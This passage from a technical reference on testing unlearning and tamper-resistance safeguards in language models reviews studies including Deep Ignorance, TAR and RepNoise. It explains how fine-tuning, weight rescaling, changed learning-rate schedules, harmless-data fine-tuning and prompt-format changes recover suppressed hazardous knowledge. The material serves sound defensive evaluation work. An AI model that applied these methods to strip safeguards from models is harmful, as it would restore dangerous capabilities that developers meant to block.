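A score can also rise when the training supplies no correct facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on data from which they had filtered hazardous biology. They then added documents in which another language model had deliberately corrupted the biology, hoping to make the hazardous knowledge harder to relearn. But training on these false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. The WMDP biology test does contain such patterns, since always picking the longest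 answer scores 46%, while random guessing scores 25%.

A tester therefore needs a control that separates knowledge already in the weights from everything else the training adds.

### Attack data that doesn't contain the answers

The simplest control is to fine-tune the model on texts that can't contain the test answers, as Łucki and colleagues did with ten retain-set examples. If the model's score then rises sharply, the knowledge was probably already in the weights.

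A score that stays low is much weaker evidence, because texts on a distant subject may fail to undo the suppression. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Pal, 2025) compared twelve unlearning methods and found that their vulnerability to fine-tuning differed substantially depending on whether the data covered the forgotten subject or other subjects. A method that passes the test with unrelated data could therefore still fail with related data.

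Fine-tuning on unrelated data can also make a model better at answering questions in general. *Probing Knowledge Recovery in Unlearned Models*, a LessWrong post, describes one unlearned model whose MMLU score rose along with its WMDP score after fine-tuning, which suggests a general improvement. The post also classifies only 40% to 47% of the recovered answers as genuine, based on the reasoning behind them. The rest came with contradictory reasoning or degenerate text. Testers can catch both problems fairly easily by reporting MMLU after the attack and asking the model for written explanations of a sample of its answers.

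### Splitting independent facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that allows a larger attack on closely related material without giving away the answers. They began by defining removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If unlearning has truly removed this fact, the resulting weights should look the same as they would if the correct answer had been 1949. In symbols, let $Y$ be the answer, $\theta$ the weights before unlearning and $U$ the unlearning method. Removal is complete when

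$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is *mutual information*, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. With two equally likely answers, it ranges from 0 bits (the weights give no clue) to 1 bit (they settle the question).

Nobody can compute this quantity directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They collect facts that nobody could guess from one another, apply unlearning to all of them, and split them at random into two sets, $T$ and $V$. They then fine-tune the unlearned model on $T$ and test it on $V$. Unlearning suppressed both sets in the same way, so training that undoes the suppression on $T$ should tend to undo it on $V$ too. But a model that had really lost both sets would still do badly on $V$, because knowing the facts in $T$ doesn't help in guessing those in $V$.

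The method depends on the facts being independent, and Deeb and Roger used four datasets:

| Dataset | Contents | How they limited shared information |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Major events of the 20th century and their dates | Used separate events, split at random |
| MMLU | Exam questions | Sorted the subjects into ten categories with little overlap and kept each category whole |
| WMDP-Deduped | Questions on hazardous knowledge | Dropped questions that tested skills or relied on the same piece of information |
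| Random Birthdays | Invented people and their years of birth | Generated names and years at random |

Each test used 628 facts for the attack and 157 for scoring. Deeb and Roger ran the unlearning on ordinary prose but the attack and scoring on multiple-choice questions, because a method should remove a fact and not just one way of phrasing it. Their main model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, already knew the material in the first three datasets, but they taught it the birthdays by fine-tuning.

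Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient ascent with an added retain term, and training on wrong answers. Among the versions that kept at least 95% of the original accuracy on retained material, the attack restored at least 88% of the original accuracy on all the facts the model had learned in pretraining. Pressure to preserve the model's other abilities doesn't explain the failure, because the attack still recovered high accuracy on the dates of events when RMU was allowed to cut accuracy on retained material to 25%.

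The 88% is not the recovered fraction used elsewhere in this reference. Deeb and Roger divide the attacked model's accuracy on $V$ by the accuracy of the original model after the same attack:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after the attack}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the attack}}$$

Attacking the original model too is sensible, because practice with multiple-choice questions can raise both models' scores. But the rate doesn't subtract what guessing would achieve. If the original scored 80%, a rate of 88% would mean the unlearned model scored about 70%, and guessing alone would give a rate of 31%. Counting only accuracy above chance, the attack would still have restored most of the knowledge, about 83%.

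The birthdays gave a different result. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the rates for the other two methods were below 35%, which is roughly what guessing would produce. Facts learned in a brief fine-tuning run may be easier to remove than facts from pretraining. This is a reason for caution about TOFU, because models also learn about its fictitious authors through fine-tuning. A method that withstands attacks on TOFU may do worse on hazardous knowledge from pretraining. However, Deeb and Roger tested only one dataset of facts taught through fine-tuning.

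To check that the birthdays were independent, they ran the attack on a Llama model that had never seen any of them. Its best score on $V$ was 31.2%. Because this was the highest score from several settings on a small test, selection alone could explain most or all of the 6 points above chance. They could not run this check on the other three datasets because Llama's pretraining data already included those facts.

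Deeb and Roger also built a model to test whether the attack could miss knowledge that was definitely there. They taught it the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to suppress some people's birthdays and keep others. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and the attack quickly raised it to 83%. They acknowledge that the attack might fail against a method that hid every fact in a different part of the model. The design also can't test whether a skill such as programming is gone, because training on some exercises would improve performance on the rest.

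### Comparing with a model that never knew

A *never-trained model* has the same architecture and training as the original but has never seen the hazardous data. If the tester attacks it with the same data and budget as the unlearned model, anything the attack teaches, including tricks for answering the questions, should raise both scores. The difference between them estimates how much the unlearned model had kept:

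$$\text{retained}(B) = \text{accuracy}_{\text{unlearned}}(B) - \text{accuracy}_{\text{never-trained}}(B)$$

where $B$ is the attack budget.

The numbers in this example are invented. Before the attack, both models score 26% on a four-option test.

| Training steps in the attack | Unlearned model (%) | Never-trained model (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 26 | 0 |
| 100 | 55 | 31 | 24 |
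| 5,000 | 58 | 58 | 0 |

After 100 training steps, the unlearned model has gained 29 points and the never-trained model has gained 5. The 24-point difference suggests that knowledge was still in the unlearned model's weights. After 5,000 steps, the scores are equal because the attack has taught both models the material. A tester who ran only the long attack could not tell whether the unlearning had worked, so the comparison has to cover several attack lengths, starting with short ones.

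Attacking the original model as well gives a ceiling. If the original scored 65% after 100 steps, the unlearned model would have kept (55 − 31) / (65 − 31), or 71%, of the advantage that prior knowledge gives. Sampling error matters because the estimate is a difference between scores. The 24-point gap would be uncertain by about 4 points either way with 1,273 questions, and by about 11 with only 157.

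A real experiment on image classifiers showed the same pattern as the 100-step row. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, 2025) reports that relearning attacks restored knowledge of forgotten examples across a wide variety of unlearning methods, while a classifier retrained from scratch without those examples stayed at 50% accuracy on them.

Retraining a model from scratch without the knowledge being tested is expensive. A tester can avoid that expense by teaching fictitious facts to one copy of a model and comparing it with a copy that never learned them, but the birthday results suggest that such facts may be unusually easy to unlearn.

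An expensive control can also mislead if its training differs from the unlearned model's in more than the hazardous data. A filter that removes hazardous biology usually removes some harmless biology too, so the control lacks background that would help it learn. It then improves too slowly under attack, which makes the unlearned model seem to have retained more than it did.

For biology, O'Brien and colleagues have published a filtered model and an unfiltered one with the same architecture and number of training tokens. A researcher could apply unlearning to the unfiltered model and use the filtered one as the control. However, the filtered model also has the problem of missing background knowledge.

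### Deep Ignorance: leaving the knowledge out

*Deep Ignorance* (August 2025) was mainly meant to test whether a model could be safeguarded by never training it on hazardous text. If training on such text gives a model hazardous knowledge, a developer could remove the text before training begins.

O'Brien and colleagues built a two-stage filter for training documents. They used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 papers related to hazardous biology. The first stage kept any document that contained fewer than two of these terms, which was about 92% of them. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, could then be used to select which of the rest to remove. The whole process used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

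The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (word-pieces). The strictest filter used no classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms, or 8.4% of the main training data. The model trained with this filter showed no loss of ability outside biology. To limit the effect of guessing strategies, the researchers dropped WMDP questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone. They also used a second test, which shows the model no list of options and compares the probability it assigns to each answer. The filtered models scored at chance on this test.

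O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on biology papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, using both full fine-tuning and low-rank adaptation. They also attacked unfiltered models protected after training by representation rerouting, either alone or combined with training against disturbances in the activations. The filtered and rerouted models resisted prompt-only attacks about equally well. Under fine-tuning, they report that the filtered models outlasted the post-training defences by more than a factor of ten. Fine-tuning on encyclopaedia text quickly broke representation rerouting but had no effect on the filtered models' hazardous knowledge. This difference is consistent with the reasoning behind the unrelated-data control, because unrelated text can release suppressed knowledge but can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

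The filtered models were less resistant to one attack, which altered their activations and raised their multiple-choice scores considerably. The attack failed on the test without answer options, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it taught the models how to answer multiple-choice questions.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding representation rerouting to the filtered models prevented this, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with the abstracts. An attacker who has the right document, or a search tool that finds it, can therefore supply the missing knowledge, though anyone with the document could also read it without a model.

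Stephen Casper, a co-author, told the University of Oxford (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The experiment supports a narrower claim, that the models had little hazardous knowledge to begin with and acquired it slowly under the attacks tested. The largest attack used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training, so the experiment doesn't show what a larger one would do.

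### Protein models: selective filtering, cheap relearning

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere, are less optimistic about the cost of an attack. In October 2026, in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, they wrote that the Deep Ignorance attack took up to 10,000 steps to recover the lost performance, whereas O'Brien and colleagues had written that the models resisted up to 10,000 steps. On the later reading, the safeguard fails at about the point where the test stopped. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one full attack would cost less than $100 if the attacker already has suitable data.

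Their own experiments used protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences by predicting hidden amino acids. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. Because they trained every model themselves, they knew how well each filtered model would have done without the filter.

Filtering made models with at least 35 million parameters worse at predicting viral proteins but barely changed their performance on other proteins. The effect grew with model size. From 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. However, in the largest model, a single family of viruses accounted for about 78% of the loss in predicting viral sequences.

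Fine-tuning on proteins from the removed families restored the lost performance. The table shows how much fine-tuning compute it took for a filtered model to match the unfiltered model of the same size at predicting viral sequences. The last column compares this with the compute used for the original training, estimated with the $6PD$ rule from the previous section.

| Parameters | Compute to recover ($10^{18}$ operations) | Share of training compute (%) |
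|---|---|---|
| 35 million | under 0.04 | under 0.1 |
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 | 0.10 to 0.16 |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 | 0.33 to 0.37 |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 | 0.25 to 0.42 |

At 3 billion parameters, recovery cost $47 to $79. The absolute cost rises with model size, which favours the defender, but even for the largest model, recovery took less than half a percent of the training compute. Fine-tuning made the models slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but this loss was much smaller than the improvement on viral ones.

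These models were never trained on the excluded proteins, so "recovery" here means learning, and the cost measured is the cost of teaching the models something new. Filtering worked as intended, since the models lacked the ability at release, but it didn't make the ability expensive to add for someone with the data. Protein models are far smaller and more specialised than chat models, so the dollar figures don't apply to large language models.

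An attacker may not even need the excluded data. Evo 2 is an open-weight model of DNA whose developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Siegel and Henderson, 2025) reports that fine-tuning its 7-billion-parameter version on related viruses restored performance on the excluded type within 50 steps, which took less than an hour on one graphics processor. The paper also reports that some of the relevant knowledge was already in the model's hidden layers. A model can use the remaining data to infer part of what a filter removed, so a model never trained on a subject may still know something about it.

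However, nobody has an unfiltered Evo 2 to compare with, so it is unclear how much of the lost ability the fine-tuning restored. Maiwald and colleagues make the same point about another study of the model.

### Why removing information doesn't guarantee slow learning

The protein results show that one family of models can relearn with little training. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, that the amount of information in a released model can't by itself guarantee that an attacker will need many training steps.

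The argument rests on the fact that two sets of weights can compute exactly the same outputs and still learn at different speeds. Take a tiny model that multiplies its input by two weights, $p$ and $q$. Only the product $m = pq$ affects the output. If $L'(m)$ is the slope of the loss, one small step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the product by about

$$\Delta m \approx -\eta\, L'(m)\,(p^2 + q^2)$$

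With $p = q = 1$, the last factor is 2. With $p = 8$ and $q = 1/8$, the product is still 1 and every output is the same, but the factor is about 64, so the product changes 32 times as fast. In this toy model an attacker could get the same effect with a higher learning rate. In a large network, though, rescaling speeds up some weights relative to others, which a single learning rate can't do.

The outputs of both versions contain the same information about the hazardous subject, so any guarantee calculated from that information alone must give both versions the same minimum number of steps. That minimum can't be larger than the number of steps the faster version needs.

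Rosati and colleagues also construct a model with no information in its output that relearns in one step. Its final layer computes

$$z = W\phi(x) + b$$

where $\phi(x)$ stands for useful features from the layers below. Setting $W$ to zero makes $z$ the same for every input, so it can't contain any information about the right answer. But the gradient for $W$ depends on $\phi(x)$, which is intact, so training can rebuild the connection immediately. This is an extreme design, and a developer who wanted to remove knowledge would not leave all the features in place. It does refute the general claim that no information means slow recovery.

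They then tested the argument on two Deep Ignorance models. They first rescaled some of the attention weights, which changes no outputs and takes one pass through those weights with no training. They then fine-tuned the models on WMDP biology questions for 293 steps with plain gradient descent, using three random seeds. The table gives the average accuracy on the questions used in the attack and on held-out questions.

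| Model | Attack questions (%) | Held-out questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Filtered | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3 | 54.0 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5 | 42.7 |

Rosati and colleagues conclude that the tamper resistance O'Brien and colleagues measured is an artefact of how the weights represent the model. The filtered model, once rescaled, becomes as accurate as the unfiltered one on the attack questions. However, the model has just trained on those questions and can memorise them, so its accuracy on them is poor evidence about its knowledge.

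On the held-out questions, rescaling closed about 9 of the 15 points between the filtered and unfiltered models. The remaining 6 points are similar in size to the variation between seeds, so they may be noise. The comparison also gives the filtered model a helpful rescaling and the unfiltered model none, whereas a fair test would look for the best rescaling of both, as an attacker would. The attack was much shorter than the one in *Deep Ignorance* and used a different optimiser and apparently different data. The result shows that part of the measured advantage depended on the weights' scaling, but it does not show that filtering gives no resistance.

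This argument does not invalidate Deeb and Roger's test. If a model has lost someone's randomly generated birthday, no amount of training on other people's birthdays will restore it, however fast the model learns. Learning speed matters when the attacker's data contains the missing information or a pattern from which the model can infer it.

A model can therefore lack knowledge without being hard to teach, and vice versa. The filtered protein models lacked knowledge that was easy to teach them. The slowed unfiltered model in the table still had its knowledge, but ended up scoring lower than the ordinary filtered model on held-out questions. A tester who saw only those two scores might conclude that the unfiltered model had less knowledge.

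The two properties also protect against different attackers. Absence helps against people who can't get the hazardous material themselves, because the model can't supply it. It does little against someone who has the material and wants a model that can explain or apply it. Only a model that is hard to teach would slow that attacker, and to measure that difficulty, the tester has to run the attack and record the resources it takes.

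### Blocking future learning

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) tries to create that difficulty on purpose. It distinguishes ordinary unlearning, which suppresses what a model already knows, from *preemptive unlearning*, which prepares a model to resist learning a forbidden subject later.

They first checked whether existing methods already do this. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model on only TOFU's retain set, so it had never seen 20 of the fictitious authors. They applied unlearning to a few facts about each of these authors, then fine-tuned the model on other facts about them, as an attacker would. Extraction strength on the attacker's facts rose from 0.112 to 0.326 with NPO and from 0.032 to 0.257 with RMU. The model had no earlier knowledge of these authors, so the whole rise came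 from the attacker's fine-tuning. Both methods had lowered the starting score but didn't stop the model from learning new facts.

Their remedy uses the small switches inside a network. A typical unit computes $h = \max(0, \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x})$ from its input $\mathbf{x}$ and weights $\mathbf{w}$. The gradient that reaches its weights is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mathbf{w}} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\partial L}{\partial h}\,\mathbf{x} & \text{if } \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} < 0 \end{cases}$$

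A unit whose sum is negative outputs zero, and training on that text does not change it. Modern models often use smoother versions, whose gradient is close to zero once the sum is negative enough. *Gradient sealing* makes the sums of selected units that negative whenever the input concerns the forbidden subject. To choose the units, the developer trains a disposable copy of the model on sample data from the subject and notes which units' sums rise. The developer then trains the original model to keep those units switched off on such text, suppress forbidden answers and preserve ordinary ability.

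Some evidence suggests that the chosen units matter. When the researchers blocked all learning through the top 10% of units in each layer, the attack's gain in extraction strength fell by 24%, more than when they blocked the same number at random. About three-quarters of the gain remained, so most of the learning went through other units. In tests on WMDP and TOFU with several model families, they report that the complete method resisted later learning better than ordinary unlearning.

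The seal works by shrinking gradients, and Rosati and colleagues have shown how much an attacker can change a model's gradients without changing its outputs. An evaluation should therefore include adaptive attacks that try to switch the sealed units back on, and attacks that change weights without using gradients. It should also include the same attacks on an unsealed model that was never trained on the subject. If teaching the subject takes 1,000 steps with the seal and 900 without it, the seal adds very little protection, even though both models start from the same low score.

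## Checking a published claim of durability

The first evidence that a safeguard is durable comes from its developer's own tests, which other researchers then need to check. Qi and colleagues checked two defences from 2024, RepNoise and TAR, by rerunning the developers' attacks on the published models and then changing small details of the tests. Both defences suited such a check because their developers had released the protected models and the code, stated a threat model, and said what would count as failure.

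### RepNoise: turning harmful activations into noise

RepNoise comes from Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*. Its loss, which pushes activations on harmful text towards noise in every layer, has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RepNoise}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} - \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}} + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z|x)\,\Vert\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

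The first term is the ordinary training loss on harmless text, and the second is gradient ascent on answers to harmful questions. The third measures how far the distribution of the activations $z$ on a harmful text $x$ is from standard random noise. For a single activation with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, it equals $\frac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + s^2 - 1 - \ln s^2)$, which is zero only when $\mu = 0$ and $s^2 = 1$. The activation then has the same distribution for every harmful text, so it carries no information about which text the model was given. The developers attribute the method's effect to its "depth", the degree to which it removes such information across all layers.

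According to Qi and colleagues, the developers reported that the protected model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The developers limited this claim to *in-distribution* attacks, in which the attacker's data resembles the data used to build the defence. They also warned that fine-tuning at high learning rates could break the defence.

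### TAR: simulating the attack during training

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) describes TAR, a method built on *meta-learning*, which chooses a model's weights according to how the model will respond to further training. Meta-learning is usually used to find weights that let a model learn new tasks quickly, but TAR uses it to try to find weights that make the model learn hazardous material slowly.

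The developers first apply an ordinary unlearning step that maps activations on hazardous text to random vectors. They then simulate attacks. In each round, the training program fine-tunes the current model on hazardous text for 64 steps and measures, at points along the way, how well the attacked versions predict other hazardous text. It then returns to the weights from before the attack and adjusts them so that the next attack will do worse. The version for biology went through 750 rounds. The objective is

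$$\min_\theta\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

$\theta$ stands for the weights and $\text{attack}(\theta)$ for the weights after a simulated attack. The tamper-resistance loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the attacked model is still bad at the hazardous subject. The retain loss combines the ordinary training loss on harmless text with a penalty for changing the model's activations on that text. The two $\lambda$ constants set the balance between the tamper-resistance and retain losses.

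Computing the exact gradient would mean tracing how a change in $\theta$ affects all 64 steps of the attack, which is impractical for a model with 8 billion weights. TAR uses a shortcut. It writes the attacked weights as $\theta' = \theta + \Delta$ and treats the attack's change $\Delta$ as a constant, so that

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\theta + \Delta) \approx \nabla_{\theta'}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\theta')$$

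The program therefore computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones.

The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ mattered a great deal. An attacker tries to lower the model's prediction loss on hazardous text, so Tamirisa and colleagues first tried to raise that loss. The attacker's loss rose sharply for the first few steps, then fell and stayed low. They switched to maximising the *entropy* of the model's predictions, which is highest when every possible next word-piece is equally likely. For the 128,256 word-pieces of Llama 3, the maximum is ln 128,256, or about 11.76. In one of their 1,000-step test attacks on the resulting model, the attacker's loss never fell below 7.

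Qi and colleagues report that the first version of the paper claimed resistance to fine-tuning for up to 5,000 steps, based on 28 test attacks. They reran attacks of 1,000 steps, a fifth of the claimed limit. Like the developers, they used only fine-tuning attacks, and they tested RepNoise mostly in cases its developers had said it could withstand.

### Does the result hold when the order of the data changes?

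The order of the attacker's examples normally varies with the random seed, but RepNoise's developers had switched off shuffling and always took the model's most probable answer. Repeating their tests would therefore have produced the same number each time.

Qi and colleagues kept the developers' model, code, settings and grader, turned shuffling on, and ran each attack five times. The published results fell within the range of the new ones. But at two of the three learning rates, the most harmful of the five runs scored almost as high as the undefended model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, after the same attack.

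TAR's results varied too. Its developers reported on three attacks against the biology safeguard. Two failed completely, and the third raised WMDP accuracy to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack with five seeds, and the best run of each exceeded 60%. The protected model started at 28.1% and the undefended model scored 71.1%, so 60% accuracy is a recovered fraction of (60 − 28.1) / (71.1 − 28.1), or 0.74.

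The developers' numbers were accurate, but each came from a single run, and results vary widely between runs. An attacker can keep trying (see the calculation in "Setting the attacker's budget"), so the figure to report for a security claim is the safeguard's worst result over several runs.

Setting a new random seed doesn't guarantee a new data order. TAR's code enabled shuffling, but a software component replaced the chosen seed with a default one. Tamirisa and colleagues later found that, as a result, their test attacks had used data orders that the simulated attacks had also used during training. The test therefore measured resistance to an order the defence had already been trained against. A tester should check that the data order differs between runs and from the orders used to build the defence.

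### Does another implementation of the same attack agree?

Two programs can both match a paper's description of an attack and still train the model differently. Qi and colleagues replaced each developer's own training code with a widely used public implementation. Attacks on RepNoise then became more successful and consistent, and the protected model ended up about as vulnerable as the undefended one. Attacks on TAR generally became more stable.

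One probable reason in RepNoise's case is a fault in how the developers' code computed the loss. An attacker wants the model to learn harmful answers, but the code also trained it to predict the questions and the padding, the filler that brings short texts up to a common length. If $m$ of a text's $n$ positions belong to the answer, the average loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{all}} = \frac{m}{n}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \frac{n-m}{n}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rest}}$$

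When a 100-token answer sits in a text padded to 400 tokens, only a quarter of the weight falls on the answer. This made the attack weaker than its description suggested. Testing the attack on an undefended model might not reveal such a fault, because even a weakened attack can succeed there.

The comparison doesn't isolate this cause, however. Qi and colleagues write that their two sets of RepNoise tests differed only in the training code, but their appendix lists another change. In the new tests, the model's answers were sampled at random instead of always being the most probable text, which could explain some of the difference.

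Qi and colleagues also found that 75.3% of RepNoise's test questions appeared in the data used for training the defence and for attacking it. This overlap could bias the result either way, because both the defence and the attack used test questions as training data. To check, they built new sets from the same source with no overlap, using up to 4,986 harmful examples for the attack and 699 questions for the test. After the attack, the model with RepNoise was still not significantly different from the model without it, so the overlap doesn't explain why the defence failed.

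### Does a small change to the settings or the data break the safeguard?

TAR's developers had included an attack in which the learning rate rises briefly at the start and then stays constant. In the rerun, this attack's results varied widely from seed to seed, and it sometimes failed. When Qi and colleagues made the rise more gradual and let the rate decline afterwards, the attack recovered most of the model's WMDP accuracy every time. Both versions took 1,000 steps and about $8.8 \times 10^{17}$ arithmetic operations.

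The researchers had found this change by studying how the defence worked. In the attacks that TAR resisted, the gradients were very large during the first few steps and the loss jumped. They suspected that oversized early updates were wrecking the model before it could learn anything, so they made them smaller. The jump largely disappeared and the loss fell smoothly towards zero.

Their explanation may be incomplete. The attacks used an adaptive optimiser, so a huge gradient need not have produced a huge update. Perhaps the loss changes so steeply around the published weights that even a normal step overshoots. Under either explanation, TAR depends heavily on the first few steps of the attack, although Tamirisa and colleagues chose the entropy loss to avoid a defence that worked only during those steps.

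Changing the data also weakened both safeguards. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples largely restored the RepNoise model's willingness to answer harmful questions. This held for two sets of harmless examples and on three benchmarks. The attacks took 3.1 to 4.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, less than half as many as the developers' own test with 10,000 harmful examples. Harmless examples are not in-distribution, so the result doesn't contradict the claim in its narrow form, but it does count against the explanation that RepNoise works by removing harmful information.

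For TAR, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned on the retain set, and WMDP biology accuracy again largely returned. This is weaker evidence than it seems. Tamirisa and colleagues had drawn the retain set from texts chosen for their relevance to biology, although Qi and colleagues describe it as irrelevant to biological weapons. The attack processed 64,000 texts, enough to teach the model something. It also took an estimated $2.5 \times 10^{18}$ operations, nearly three times as many as the most compute-intensive of the developers' attacks in the rerun, although Qi and colleagues say that their new settings added no noticeable compute.

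A result in their appendix is a better answer to the objection. Under some settings and seeds, fine-tuning on biology texts also restored the model's accuracy on the chemistry and cybersecurity questions. Biology texts are a poor source of cybersecurity facts, so that knowledge had almost certainly been in the weights all along.

An evaluator can't try every schedule and dataset, but can check whether the developers searched the range of settings their claim covers. If they tested only one schedule, they should claim resistance only for that schedule.

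### Does the score depend on how the tester asks?

The next check changed the prompt format and left the weights unchanged. Testers usually give the model WMDP questions as plain text and compare the probabilities of the four answer letters. Qi and colleagues tried the first published TAR model with the chat layout that Llama 3 was trained to expect. They also tried adding the marker that normally starts a text. The table gives accuracy on the biology questions, including for a second TAR model the developers released later.

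| Format of the question | Undefended (%) | First TAR model (%) | Second TAR model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 71.1 | 24.0 | 28.1 |
| Chat layout | 56.5 | 30.0 | 25.1 |
| Plain, with opening marker | 73.2 | 39.8 | 24.3 |
| Chat layout, with opening marker | 50.2 | 35.4 | 25.1 |

With plain questions, the first TAR model shows no measurable knowledge, but adding a single marker raises its score by almost 16 points. The format also affects the undefended model, so the fairest comparison is within a row. In the last row, the undefended model scores 25.2 points above chance and the first TAR model scores 10.4 points above, so the TAR model has kept about 41% of the measurable knowledge. The same calculation for the first row shows no retained knowledge.

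Even these figures understate how much a user could learn from the model. In the chat layout, it tended to reply in sentences that didn't begin with an option's letter, so the probabilities at the first position were a poor measure of its answer. Qi and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o and, separately, human readers identify the chosen option from the full reply. The first TAR model scored above 45% by either method.

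Testers should try a few reasonable formats and read some complete replies before they fine-tune anything. If accuracy returns at this stage, the claim of unlearning has failed.

### What else did the defence change?

Tamirisa and colleagues reported that TAR reduces general ability. In their biology results, accuracy on MMLU subjects outside the restricted field fell from 67.3% to 54.7%. Qi and colleagues tested both TAR models on a wider set of tasks. Because the models were very sensitive to format, the team ran each test with and without the opening marker and reported whichever result was better for the model.

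| Test | Undefended | First TAR model | Second TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice (%) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics (%) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| BBH, varied reasoning tasks (%) | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| HumanEval, programming (%) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| MT-Bench, conversation (1 to 10) | 6.8 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| SORRY-Bench, harmful requests answered (%) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
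| HEx-PHI, harmful requests answered (%) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

The mathematics score shows a model that can no longer do a basic job, though a developer who looked only at MMLU might accept the loss of about ten points. MMLU requires only a letter, while the mathematics, reasoning and programming tests require a written-out answer, and the TAR models often wrote nonsense. The second model is also more fragile than its results in the most favourable format suggest, since its programming score was 0% with the opening marker.

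In the last two rows, which measure safety itself, the TAR models answered more harmful requests than the undefended model did. Qi and colleagues suggest that the extra training may have made the model forget some of its original refusal training. A developer who measured only WMDP would have released a model that was worse at refusing harmful requests.

The second TAR model also had trouble with harmless questions about biology. Qi and colleagues asked 100 of them, such as what microbiology is, and measured the *perplexity* of the replies with GPT-2, an older language model. If GPT-2 gives the $i$-th of a reply's $n$ word-pieces the probability $p_i$, the perplexity is

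$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i\right)$$

A perplexity of 16 means the text is about as hard to predict as a random choice among 16 equally likely options at each step. The undefended model's replies averaged 3.8 and the first TAR model's averaged 5.0. The second TAR model's averaged 16.4, or 91.6 with the opening marker. Asked about microbiology, the second model returned unrelated fragments in several languages. Perplexity measures only fluency, and repetitive text can score well, so a low value doesn't show that an answer is correct.

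### How TAR's claim changed

Tamirisa and colleagues released the first TAR model on 7 August 2024 in their public code repository, *tamper-resistance* (2024). On 14 October they announced a data contamination problem and asked evaluators to use a new model instead. The set of harmless conversations they had used as retain data contained a significant amount of material from the forget set, so TAR had been preserving some of the knowledge it was supposed to suppress. After they cleaned the data and retrained with the same method, changing the prompt format no longer brought the answers back, as the last column of the first table shows. The retrained model also answered ordinary biology questions much worse.

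In the revised paper, Tamirisa and colleagues narrowed their claim to resistance against "hundreds of steps" and listed 26 attacks, which last 500 steps by default. After correcting the fault with the seeds, they confirmed that results at 1,000 steps varied with the order of the data. Up to 500 steps, the attacker's loss stayed high for nearly all their attacks, whatever the order.

The 1,000-step results from Qi and colleagues therefore refute the original claim but don't directly test the revised one. Testing the revised claim would require running the more gradual schedule for 500 steps or fewer. The revised headline figure, 35.2% accuracy on WMDP biology after an attack, is still an average, now over 26 attacks with three seeds each. The paper acknowledges that TAR's resistance to low-rank fine-tuning varies.

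### What the defences achieved

Qi and colleagues credit both teams with early progress and accept that methods like these may make attacks harder in some cases. The revised TAR paper's results support this for the attacks it tested. Average accuracy after the 26 attacks was 61.6% with the initial unlearning step alone and 35.2% with the simulated attacks added. RMU ended at 64.9% under the same attacks.

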